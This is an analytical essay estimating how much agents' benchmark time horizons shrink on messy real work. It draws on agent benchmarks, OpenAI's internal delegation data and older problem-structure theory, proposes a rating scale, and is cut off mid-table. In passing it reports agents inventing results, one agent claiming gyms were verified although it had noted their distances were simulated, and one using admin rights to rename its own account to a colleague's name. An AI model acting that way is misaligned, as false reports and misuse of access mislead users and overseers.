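GPT-5 scored zero on timing mostly because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while models were thinking, its score rose to 34%. With the clock running, more reasoning raised its score from 32% to 69% on ordinary execution but lowered it from 5% to zero on timing. Faster computers would help, and so would a model that thought less about urgent decisions. Even with the clock stopped, GPT-5 scored half as high on timing as on execution. Some scenarios require several actions at nearly the same time, which the agents' control loop could not fully handle.

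The two groups that reuse scenarios are a fairer basis for estimating a discount on time horizons than the drop from execution to adaptability, which compares different scenarios that may not be equally long. GPT-5 averaged 48% across the five original groups. If the 160 reused scenarios are typical of all 800, noise lowered that average to 35%, and working through other agents lowered it from 48% to 18%. With β at 0.6, the conversion rule gives discounts of about 1.8 for noise and about five for working through other agents. For Claude 4 Sonnet, both discounts are about 1.5. These figures are rough because that β comes from software tasks.

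The other agents in these scenarios were instances of the same model, and they carried out whatever subtasks the main agent gave them. The results therefore show the drawbacks of delegating work through messages, but little about how an agent would deal with a rival or a colleague with different priorities.

### When one mistake is enough

Suppose again that an agent makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, and that a job has 50 steps. If the agent notices every mistake and can redo the step, it finishes after about 51 steps on average. If any mistake ruins the job, it succeeds only if it gets all 50 steps right, and the probability of that is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

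Most work lies between these extremes. The earlier formula for mistakes an agent misses also applies to mistakes it can't repair, and gives the results in the table.

| Share of mistakes that are fatal | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Job length at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No limit |
| 10% | 90% | 346 steps |
| 25% | 78% | 138 steps |
| 50% | 61% | 69 steps |
| All | 36% | 34 steps |

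An agent can therefore manage jobs ten times longer when one mistake in ten is fatal than when all of them are.

The table assumes that a mistake at any step is permanent. In practice, an agent often knows which steps can't be undone, such as sending a payment. If only five of the 50 steps are permanent and it can repair mistakes on the rest, it finishes 90% of the time. If it also checks those five before acting and catches half its mistakes, it finishes 95% of the time. It could instead ask a person to approve them. By the rule for clarifying questions, an agent that is 99% sure should still ask if a wrong action would be more than 100 times as bad as the interruption.

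### Where long runs go wrong

The number of steps in a run can be a poor guide to the stakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, in which the agent took 98 actions but only two changed anything outside the agent. It was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

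The agent could have restored the account name and written to the right person at any time, but it never noticed that anything was wrong. A mistake that an agent could easily repair can do as much damage as an irreversible one if the agent doesn't find it.

For their main study, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read 95 other failed runs from systems of several cooperating agents and look for the earliest fault that led to each failure. In runs from the larger of the two collections, that fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. The most common kinds were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

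In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Restoring a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would still have believed it was right and made the same mistake again.

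The study can't show how often agents recover from early mistakes, because every run in the sample failed. If an agent had fixed its mistake, the run would usually have succeeded and been left out. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that none of the agents' responses fully removed the fault. No human has checked the full set of Claude's classifications, but people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those.

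Wang and colleagues also use a simple model to show how repairing errors can prevent irreversible failure. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of acquiring an error. Until the agent repairs it, the error has a 5% chance per step of causing irreversible failure. Without repairs, about 10% of runs avoid such failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% do. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why finding mistakes early can matter as much as making fewer.

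### Acting without knowing whether it worked

None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so they provide no evidence about actions that cannot be undone. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested one common way for such actions to go wrong. An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, but the connection drops before the service confirms the charge. The customer may pay twice if the agent tries again, or not pay if the first charge never went through and the agent gives up.

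Sah and colleagues ran 12 simulated business processes with and without such a fault. Without it, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded 79% of the time. When the confirmation was lost and the control loop simply repeated the action, they recovered in 21% of the cases they could otherwise handle. In 58% of all the faulty runs, the action took effect more than once. When the fault occurred before the action took effect, the same loop recovered 78% of the time.

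Much of this failure comes from the control loop, which retried automatically after any error, so the 21% is a poor measure of the models' judgment. With only 12 processes, it is also imprecise: the interval for Gemini runs from 3% to 44%. But stronger models make the same kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, LIMBO, where, in 56% to 74% of episodes, frontier models duplicated an action that was already under way or had been requested twice.

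The best remedy was to change the services rather than the agent. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise and ignore repeated requests, recovery rose to 97%. The same model could therefore be fairly safe with one company's payment system and unsafe with another's, so a single downward adjustment for irreversible work would be misleading.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small games for it, most of them private, and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

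Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. To score each level, the testers divide the human baseline's number of moves by the agent's and square the result, with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%, and the testers stop it once it has used five times as many.

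In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. The record then rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% with Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

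Part of the original gap came from the test setup. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With similar settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. But the rise from 0.5% to 79% happened without those settings, so most of it must have come from better models.

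The speed of this rise is a reason not to assume that a large gap will last. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more moves than people even after the models could solve the games. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Not every model has this ability, though. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, at 2.8%.

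It is less clear how far the result applies to real work, where conditions can change and mistakes can't always be undone. The games are deterministic, and nothing happens between the player's moves. Some have an undo button, and losing harms nobody. Developers can also generate similar games and let a model play them millions of times. The official leaderboard tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, but ARC Prize can't inspect everything a company trains on, and it believes that models had practised on material like its two earlier benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system built for ARC Prize's own contest scored 72.56% on a separate set of private games, so specialised preparation can work.

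ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same basic demands as real tasks: handling novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. If so, an agent that can't discover the goal of a small game will probably struggle in an unfamiliar organisation. An agent that passes may still struggle there, because it can't restart the organisation after a mistake, so passing the games is weaker evidence about real tasks than failing them.

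Simulations could provide some of the missing practice. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2's scoring so that developers can train models with it, and they expect models trained this way to solve the benchmark eventually. This training could make agents much better at handling late messages and changed appointments. It would help less with negotiation, unless the simulated people responded to offers much as real people do.

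## How much shorter are horizons on real work, and is the gap closing?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI had an effective horizon of about two and a half hours on the research tasks that staff delegated to them. The best models' horizon on METR's benchmark was about a working week, or 16 times as long. Much of that gap may come from how the two organisations count human hours, because METR times newcomers while OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. The gap seems to have changed little since March at a 50% success rate, but it has probably grown at 80%.

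### A discount from OpenAI's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. The success rates in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons come from the conversion rule, assuming that β is 0.6 and that a typical task falls in the middle of its time band.

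| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Effective horizon in March | Effective horizon in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 45 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 40 minutes | 2.9 hours |

The log-odds of 46% are −0.16, for example, so for a three-hour task

log₂ 3 − log₂ h′ = 0.16/0.6 ≈ 0.27

and h′ is 2.5 hours. The two bands give similar horizons, which suggests that a curve fitted to METR's software tasks describes OpenAI's work tolerably well.

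If Faisal's benchmark horizon of one working week means 40 hours, the discount is a factor of 16 using the first band and 14 using the second. Neither figure is precise, because ErnestScribbler allows for systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in METR's human times, which alone would put the first figure anywhere between 7 and 37.

Two months earlier, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent with a 2.5-hour horizon would finish a three-day task alone only about one time in eight, but OpenAI's intern works under human direction, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention.

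If the same was true in October, agents with some help succeeded on at least 70% of those tasks, which corresponds to a horizon of about 16 hours and a discount of only 2.5. The calculation is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, but it suggests that occasional help from a researcher can make up a large part of the shortfall. METR's agents get no such help, so the discount of 16 is the like-for-like figure.

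### Whose hours?

In a small side experiment, Kwa and colleagues took real issues from METR's own code and timed both its maintainers and outside contractors who were new to it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Low-context time is how long a task takes a newcomer, and high-context time is how long it takes someone who already knows the project.

If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the project, a task that takes one of them 2.5 hours would take a newcomer between 12.5 and 45 hours. METR's 40 hours are a newcomer's hours, so the ratio of METR's figure to OpenAI's would fall from 16 to between 0.9 and 3.2. At the lower end, there would be no gap left to attribute to messiness.

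That correction is probably too large, because a newcomer does much of the work of learning a project only once. If a newcomer needs three hours to learn the project and then works at half an insider's speed, a fix that takes an insider 20 minutes would take the newcomer 3 hours 40 minutes. That is 11 times as long, well within the range METR found. A task that takes an insider 2.5 hours would take the newcomer eight hours, only 3.2 times as long. The discount would then fall from 16 to 5.

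The correction also depends on whose time OpenAI was estimating. The September report sorts tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", which could mean an insider or a competent outsider. If the estimates already assume an outsider, no correction is needed and the figure remains 16.

The full discount of 16 is the right one for estimating how much of a researcher's afternoon an agent can take over, since missing context is a real handicap wherever agents start without it. A discount between one and five is more plausible for the narrower question of how much vague goals and poor feedback shorten horizons. It is also closer to the earlier results, where reviewers' standards cut horizons by a factor of about three and missing instructions by about two.

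### Who picks the tasks, and who grades them?

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices could have affected its comparison. If researchers hand over only tasks they expect an agent to manage, the 46% overstates what agents can do. The rise from 23% would understate agents' progress if, as agents improved, researchers gave them harder tasks of the same length.

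People rarely delegate some kinds of work to agents. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Deciding what to work on is among the messiest parts of research, so a discount for research as a whole would be larger than one for delegated tasks.

The grading is also uncertain. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Tasks with vague goals are presumably more likely to have unclear outcomes, so the success rates probably overrepresent tasks with clear goals.

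The agents may also have been weaker than the ones METR measured. Researchers use a mix of models, and some of October's work probably went to ones with shorter horizons than GPT-6 Astra's.

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for model inference and serving (running a finished model for its users), according to EconoTimes. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the conversion rule would give a horizon about 16 times as long for monitoring as for writing this code. That difference within one company's research would be as large as the gap between its research and METR's benchmark.

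The order is also surprising, because agents are supposed to be best at writing code, and monitoring sounds like a job in changing surroundings. Perhaps a training run supplies a steady stream of readings to check, while serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run very fast. The tasks may also have differed in length. Either way, the discount isn't necessarily small for coding and large for everything else.

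### From a discount to a delay

If horizons on tidy tasks double every T months, and horizons on messy work are D times shorter but grow at the same rate, messy work reaches any given length later by

delay = T × log₂ D

With T at 3.6 months, a discount of 16 means a delay of about 14 months, and a discount of 3 means less than six months. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of D, doubling the discount adds only one doubling time, so errors in D change a forecast fairly little.

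Errors in the growth rate are less forgiving. If messy work has its own, longer doubling time T′, the delay before it reaches a length H becomes

delay = T′ × log₂ D + (T′ − T) × log₂(H/h)

where h is today's horizon on tidy tasks and D is today's discount. The second term grows with H, so the longer the jobs in question, the later agents manage them relative to the benchmark.

### How have earlier estimates fared?

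METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compared nine benchmarks that had published scores and at least rough human completion times. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that matched that score. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months.

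Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which METR described as being about two years behind. The delay formula gives a similar figure, 23 months, for a discount of 50 and a doubling time of four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the low level, since OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures on that benchmark to them.

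OSWorld scores have since risen from about one in eight tasks completed in 2024 to about two in three in 2026, according to Claw Times's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. At a β of 0.6, that means the agents' time horizon doubled 4.4 times in roughly two years, or once every five and a half months. METR's expectation of continued exponential growth has held up, but these agents did not catch up with software agents, whose horizons were doubling faster. OSWorld is now a poor measure of further progress, because people complete only about 73% of its tasks.

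METR also examined Tesla's driver-assistance system, the study's only case from real-world use. Its horizon grew the slowest, doubling about every 20 months. If software horizons double every four months, the ratio between the two grows about fivefold each year. A car depends on different models and hardware from a coding agent, so this is weak evidence about office work. But it shows that one domain can fall steadily further behind another while both improve exponentially.

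Epoch AI's 2025 essay on what became known as "ten minute AGI" gave three reasons why people still wrote their own ten-minute emails even though AI models could do hour-long tasks. First, horizons vary by orders of magnitude between domains, and by the same method chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Second, many jobs need far more than 50% reliability, and a naive extrapolation put the 99% horizon under a minute when the 50% horizon was an hour. Third, real tasks depend on context. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer but may not know whether the recipient wants the job.

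The essay predicted that agents would pass 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025, up from a little over 40% at the time. The figure of two in three suggests this was too optimistic. The essay's argument about context has held up better. METR's contractors had the necessary skills but were slow, largely because they lacked the maintainers' knowledge, and OpenAI's agents may well be in the same position.

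The timelines forecast behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, first estimated when agents would master a benchmark of checkable AI research problems. It then added months for difficulties the benchmark left out, including working without outside feedback.

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this speed-up is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the horizons seen inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100.

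Both could be right, because agents can speed up research without finishing long jobs alone if people run many of them at once on short ones. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. The speed-up therefore doesn't show that the allowance for missing feedback was too large, nor does Naam's comparison show that it was too small, since neither separates feedback from everything else that makes work messy.

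### The gap at 80% success

Naam argues that the gap is growing, using a stricter standard: the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time. To measure the gap, he estimates a model's METR horizon from Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, then divides it by the horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI.

| Benchmark side of the comparison | Times OpenAI's horizon | Times Google's horizon |
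|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The middle row corresponds to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, so the real-work horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The first row measures messiness better because it compares like with like. The fourfold difference between the first two rows for OpenAI comes from comparing different models. METR's own results also fit the lower figure. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the original paper, a 50% horizon of a working week implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

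Differences in β may help explain why the discount is 33 or 40 at one standard and 16 at the other. Fitting a separate curve to OpenAI's two bands for each month, instead of assuming a β of 0.6, gives a β of 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

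The curve flattened because agents became much better at tasks lasting several hours, while their estimated reliability on short tasks barely moved. This agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 17-minute estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it relies on just two points per month and extrapolates the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour.

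Naam discusses an objection about impossible tasks, which METR tries to keep out of its suite. Suppose agents cannot complete 15% of what researchers ask, because they lack access to some system or the request rests on a false premise. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. At a β of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. As agents improve, their success rate also approaches the 85% ceiling, so the curve flattens and the gap at 80% widens even if they handle messiness no worse than before.

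The ceiling still matters to anyone who relies on agents. An agent that says early on that a request is impossible, as a good employee would, is more useful than one that spends a day on it. But raising the ceiling would take better access and clearer requests as much as a better model.

The 80% comparison has another weakness. Horizons of nine to 17 minutes fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, where a small difference in ability produces a large difference in minutes. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, part of the 33-fold discount comes from the shape of the scale.

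### A constant discount or a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. The 50% horizons at OpenAI show little sign of a growing gap. With β at 0.6, they doubled every 4.0 months based on the first band and every 3.3 months based on the second, compared with every 3.6 months on the benchmark.

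The levels also suggest that the gap held steady. Cotra reported a benchmark horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, when OpenAI's agents managed about 45 minutes on real work. That is a 16-fold discount, the same as in October. The match is partly luck, since the interval around the 12-hour estimate is consistent with discounts from 7 to almost 90, and the models came from different companies. Letting β change between the months also lengthens the doubling time on real work to five months. Seven months of growth at that rate would have widened the gap by about half, and these data cannot rule that out.

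Some of the disagreement may come from whether people measure the gap as a ratio or as a difference in hours. When both horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio stays fixed while the difference grows. Between March and October, the benchmark horizon's lead over the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew from about 11 hours to more than 37. Someone who watches agents finish week-long programming tasks and still fail at an afternoon's research will therefore see a widening gap, even though the same figures form parallel lines on a logarithmic scale.

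The evidence for a gap is more convincing for work that OpenAI's success rates hardly cover. Newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between research proposals, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. According to The Rundown AI, people who spoke to OpenAI for its November report still complained about agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining. That may be an early sign that the gap is closing, though "helped" could describe a small contribution or a large one.

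On mildly messy work, by contrast, the evidence suggests that agents are improving. In METR's 2025 data, success rates rose equally on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure, and the figure can't be converted into a time horizon, but the increase would be hard to explain if agents were improving only on tidy tasks.

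In its study of nine benchmarks, METR wrote that it didn't know whether time horizons on real tasks differ from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. Data since then favour a roughly constant factor for delegated technical work at 50% success. For choosing research directions, nobody has a long enough trend to tell.

The forecast for real work depends heavily on whether the gap stays constant or widens. At its present pace, the benchmark horizon would grow from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If the horizon on delegated research stays 16 times shorter, it would reach a working year in just under three years. If horizons on real work double every five months instead, it would take four years, and if they double at half the benchmark's rate, almost six.

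## How can tasks be graded along these dimensions?

Two raters can grade a task's messiness on five scales: how fully the instructions specify the result, how soon the worker learns whether the work is going well, how much the surroundings change, how hard mistakes are to undo, and who or what judges the result. An extra term in METR's formula turns the grades into an effective horizon. Nobody has properly measured how much each point should count, but rough calculations from existing experiments suggest that each point divides the horizon by 1.4 to 1.8.

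### What older classifications add

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, listed six features of a well-structured problem. A program can test any proposed solution. The solver can describe in advance the start, the goal and every state in between, as well as every possible move and anything it might learn along the way. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the description accurately predicts the effects. All of this takes a practical amount of computation and search.

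Simon thought that hardly any real problem has all six marks. Choosing a single chess move comes fairly close, but playing a whole game does not, because a player can't take back a move and the opponent's reply may create a different problem. An architect designing a house starts without a definite test of a good design or a complete list of possible materials, and even the finished plans don't show whether the roof will leak.

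Simon concluded that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver, and that how structured they are depends partly on the solver's abilities. Someone has already done this preparation for every benchmark task, so time horizons don't measure it. But Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that AI would need entirely new methods for the ill-structured ones.

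The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber wrote about irreversibility in the same year. According to FoAM's list of their ideas, "wicked problems" in social policy have no final test of success, and people can't learn to solve them by trial and error because every attempt has lasting consequences.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) use "wicked" more narrowly in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. They distinguish the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. A learning environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't. In one example, a doctor felt patients' tongues and then predicted that the patients would fall ill. He was always right, because his hands were spreading the disease. His feedback was clear but misleading, so a feedback scale should measure accuracy as well as speed. A coding agent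 can have a similar problem if it learns from automated tests and then works for maintainers who want more than the tests check.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* classifies an agent's environment by seven properties. The first four are whether the agent can observe everything relevant, whether other agents are present, whether the outcomes of actions are certain, and whether early decisions affect later ones. The other three are whether the environment changes while the agent is thinking, whether time and actions come in distinct steps, and whether the agent knows the rules. Driving a taxi is difficult in almost all of these ways, although the driver usually knows the rules.

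These properties can vary independently. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have unknown rules but don't change between moves, while Gaia2's simulated phone has familiar apps but time keeps passing between the agent's actions. Russell and Norvig's scheme takes the measure of success as given, so it doesn't cover vague instructions or disputed scores.

### Can ratings predict success?

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks. They rated each item on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and the logarithm of the time a person takes to complete it.

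Each level has a fixed meaning and comes with three example items. At level 3, for instance, a group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who can solve the item, but a group of 100 would not. The AI model GPT-4o rated the items, and five people checked a sample. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86.

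Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from an item's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by AUROC, which measures how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Items to predict | From ADeLe ratings | From the item's text, using a trained language model |
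|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Predictions based on the ratings held up better on unfamiliar material than those based on the text, but the prediction score for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge o1.

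Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 2025 paper has AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, so "accuracy" may be a loose name for AUROC, which isn't the percentage of predictions that are right.

ADeLe leaves out messy work by design. The researchers chose benchmarks with objective answers, removed items that GPT-4o judged clearly ambiguous or subjective, and dropped items whose answers two AI graders marked differently. Their results therefore show that ratings against written levels can predict success, but they don't show that ratings of messiness can.

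*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations on eight scales, which cover some of the properties that time horizons leave out. The scales include how objectively someone can verify the result, how often feedback arrives, how much the worker can observe, and how long the chain of decisions is. The ratings estimate how easily developers could train a model on a task rather than how well current agents perform it.

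The index averages the eight scores, which can hide important differences. A task that scores 6 out of 10 on every scale gets the same index as one that scores 10 on four scales and 2 on the other four. The second task might be impossible to train on because nobody can verify the result, even if its software is very convenient.

People's ratings of how hard a task looks are a poor substitute for a separate scale for each dimension. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks carried out through a computer's screen, 76% of the tasks that people rated hard were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people rated easy. The paper attributes the mismatch to perception and interaction with the screen, and concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to general computer use.

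### A procedure for grading messiness

No scale described above covers all five properties, so the procedure here is a synthesis of them. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Raters should first specify the task and the worker. "Fix the bug" is too vague to grade, because its messiness depends on whether the worker has a test for the bug, can ask the person who reported it, and needs a maintainer's approval. A problem's structure also depends on the solver, so raters should have a particular person in mind, such as a competent newcomer with the same tools and contacts as the agent. If they graded the task for the agent itself, they might call it messy because they expected the agent to fail.

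Evaluators should also use the same control loop for the agent on every task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better control loop. If the loop differed between tidy and messy tasks, its effect would look like an effect of messiness.

Raters then give the task 0 to 3 points on each of five dimensions, with higher scores for messier work.

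| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The instructions contain everything needed | The worker can find missing details in the files | Only another person can supply missing details | The worker has to help decide what the goal is |
| Feedback | An accurate check takes minutes, as often as needed | Checks are rough, limited or take hours | Useful signs take days or depend on opinion | No reliable sign comes before the work ends |
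| Change | Only the worker changes anything | Changes or deadlines are predictable | Unexpected events can force a new plan | Other people adapt to what the worker does |
| Reversibility | The worker can restore any earlier state | The worker can repair any mistake at some cost | The worker can only make up for some mistakes | One plausible mistake can permanently ruin the result |
| Scoring | A program decides | A program decides most of it, and a person checks stated points | Experts judge the whole and usually agree | Experts often disagree, or the result takes years to judge |

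The change scale includes deadlines because an action can lose value while the worker waits. *ReLiveGym* (2026) has eight tasks built on replayed real-world data. In one, agents can revise a forecast until the answer is known, but earlier forecasts earn more credit. That rule alone would give the task one point on the change scale.

The 2-point level for reversibility comes from *Revisable by Design* (2026), which calls an action "compensable" if nothing can exactly undo it but a further action can make the situation acceptable. A refund and an apology might compensate for a mistaken charge. The paper also defines a reversibility ratio for each task. Because the ratio depends only on the tools available, evaluators can calculate it before the work begins. The ratio is objective, but it doesn't show how much the task relies on its irreversible tools. An agent with 20 tools may have only one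 whose effects it can't undo and still need that one for the decisive step.

Two people grade each task independently and write a reason for every score. Zhou and colleagues' raters discussed an item whenever their scores differed by two points or more, and the same rule would work here. Evaluators should keep both the original and the agreed scores, since discussion can hide how unclear a scale is.

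Finally, evaluators report the five grades beside the task's length without combining them. Length should mean active working time, excluding time people spend waiting, as in *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing agents' abilities. Otherwise, a task whose test runs overnight would count as both longer and messier because of the same delay.

### From grades to an effective horizon

The grades enter METR's formula as an extra term:

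logit p = β(log₂ h − log₂ t) − Σγₖmₖ

As before, t is the time the task takes a person, and logit p is the log-odds of success. The grade on dimension k is mₖ, and the weight γₖ is the log-odds an agent loses for each point on that dimension. Σ means the losses are summed over all five dimensions. With no messiness, the formula is the same as METR's.

Psychologists have used a similar formula, the linear logistic test model, since 1973. As Zhou and colleagues explain, it calculates a test item's difficulty from its demands, using the same weights for every test taker. It can therefore predict performance on items that nobody has attempted.

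To find the effective horizon, set p to one half. The log-odds are then zero, and solving for t gives

h′ = h · 2^(−Σγₖmₖ/β)

Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon on tidy tasks, β is 0.6, and every γ is 0.3. On work with four points of messiness, it loses 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 in log-odds. Dividing by 0.6 gives two doublings, so the effective horizon falls by a factor of four, to 10 hours. The agent would succeed on 77% of tidy 10-hour tasks and half of the messy ones.

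The result depends heavily on γ. The effective horizon would be 20 hours with a γ of 0.15 and four hours with a γ of 0.5.

The 40-hour horizon must also come from tasks that score zero for messiness. If the benchmark's tasks average one point, the messy work is only three points messier, and the effective horizon is 14 hours.

If the weights stay the same for every new model, the discount for each kind of messy work stays constant. Evaluators could check whether the gap is closing by estimating the weights separately for models released at different times. If γ fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the discount for a task scoring four points would halve, from a factor of four to a factor of two.

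### A bug fix and a research paper

In the first example, a newcomer to a software library fixes a bug in how the library converts dates. The instructions include a test that fails now and should pass once the bug is fixed. The work takes two hours. In the second, a trained researcher who is new to a topic finds a question about how AI models learn, runs experiments, and writes a paper for a leading conference. Suppose this takes 500 hours.

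| Dimension | Bug fix with tests | Research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0: the test defines the required behaviour | 3: the researcher chooses the question |
| Feedback | 0: the test runs in seconds | 2: experiments give results within days, but only colleagues' opinions indicate whether the question is worthwhile |
| Change | 0: the worker has a private copy of the code | 2: another group may publish the same result first |
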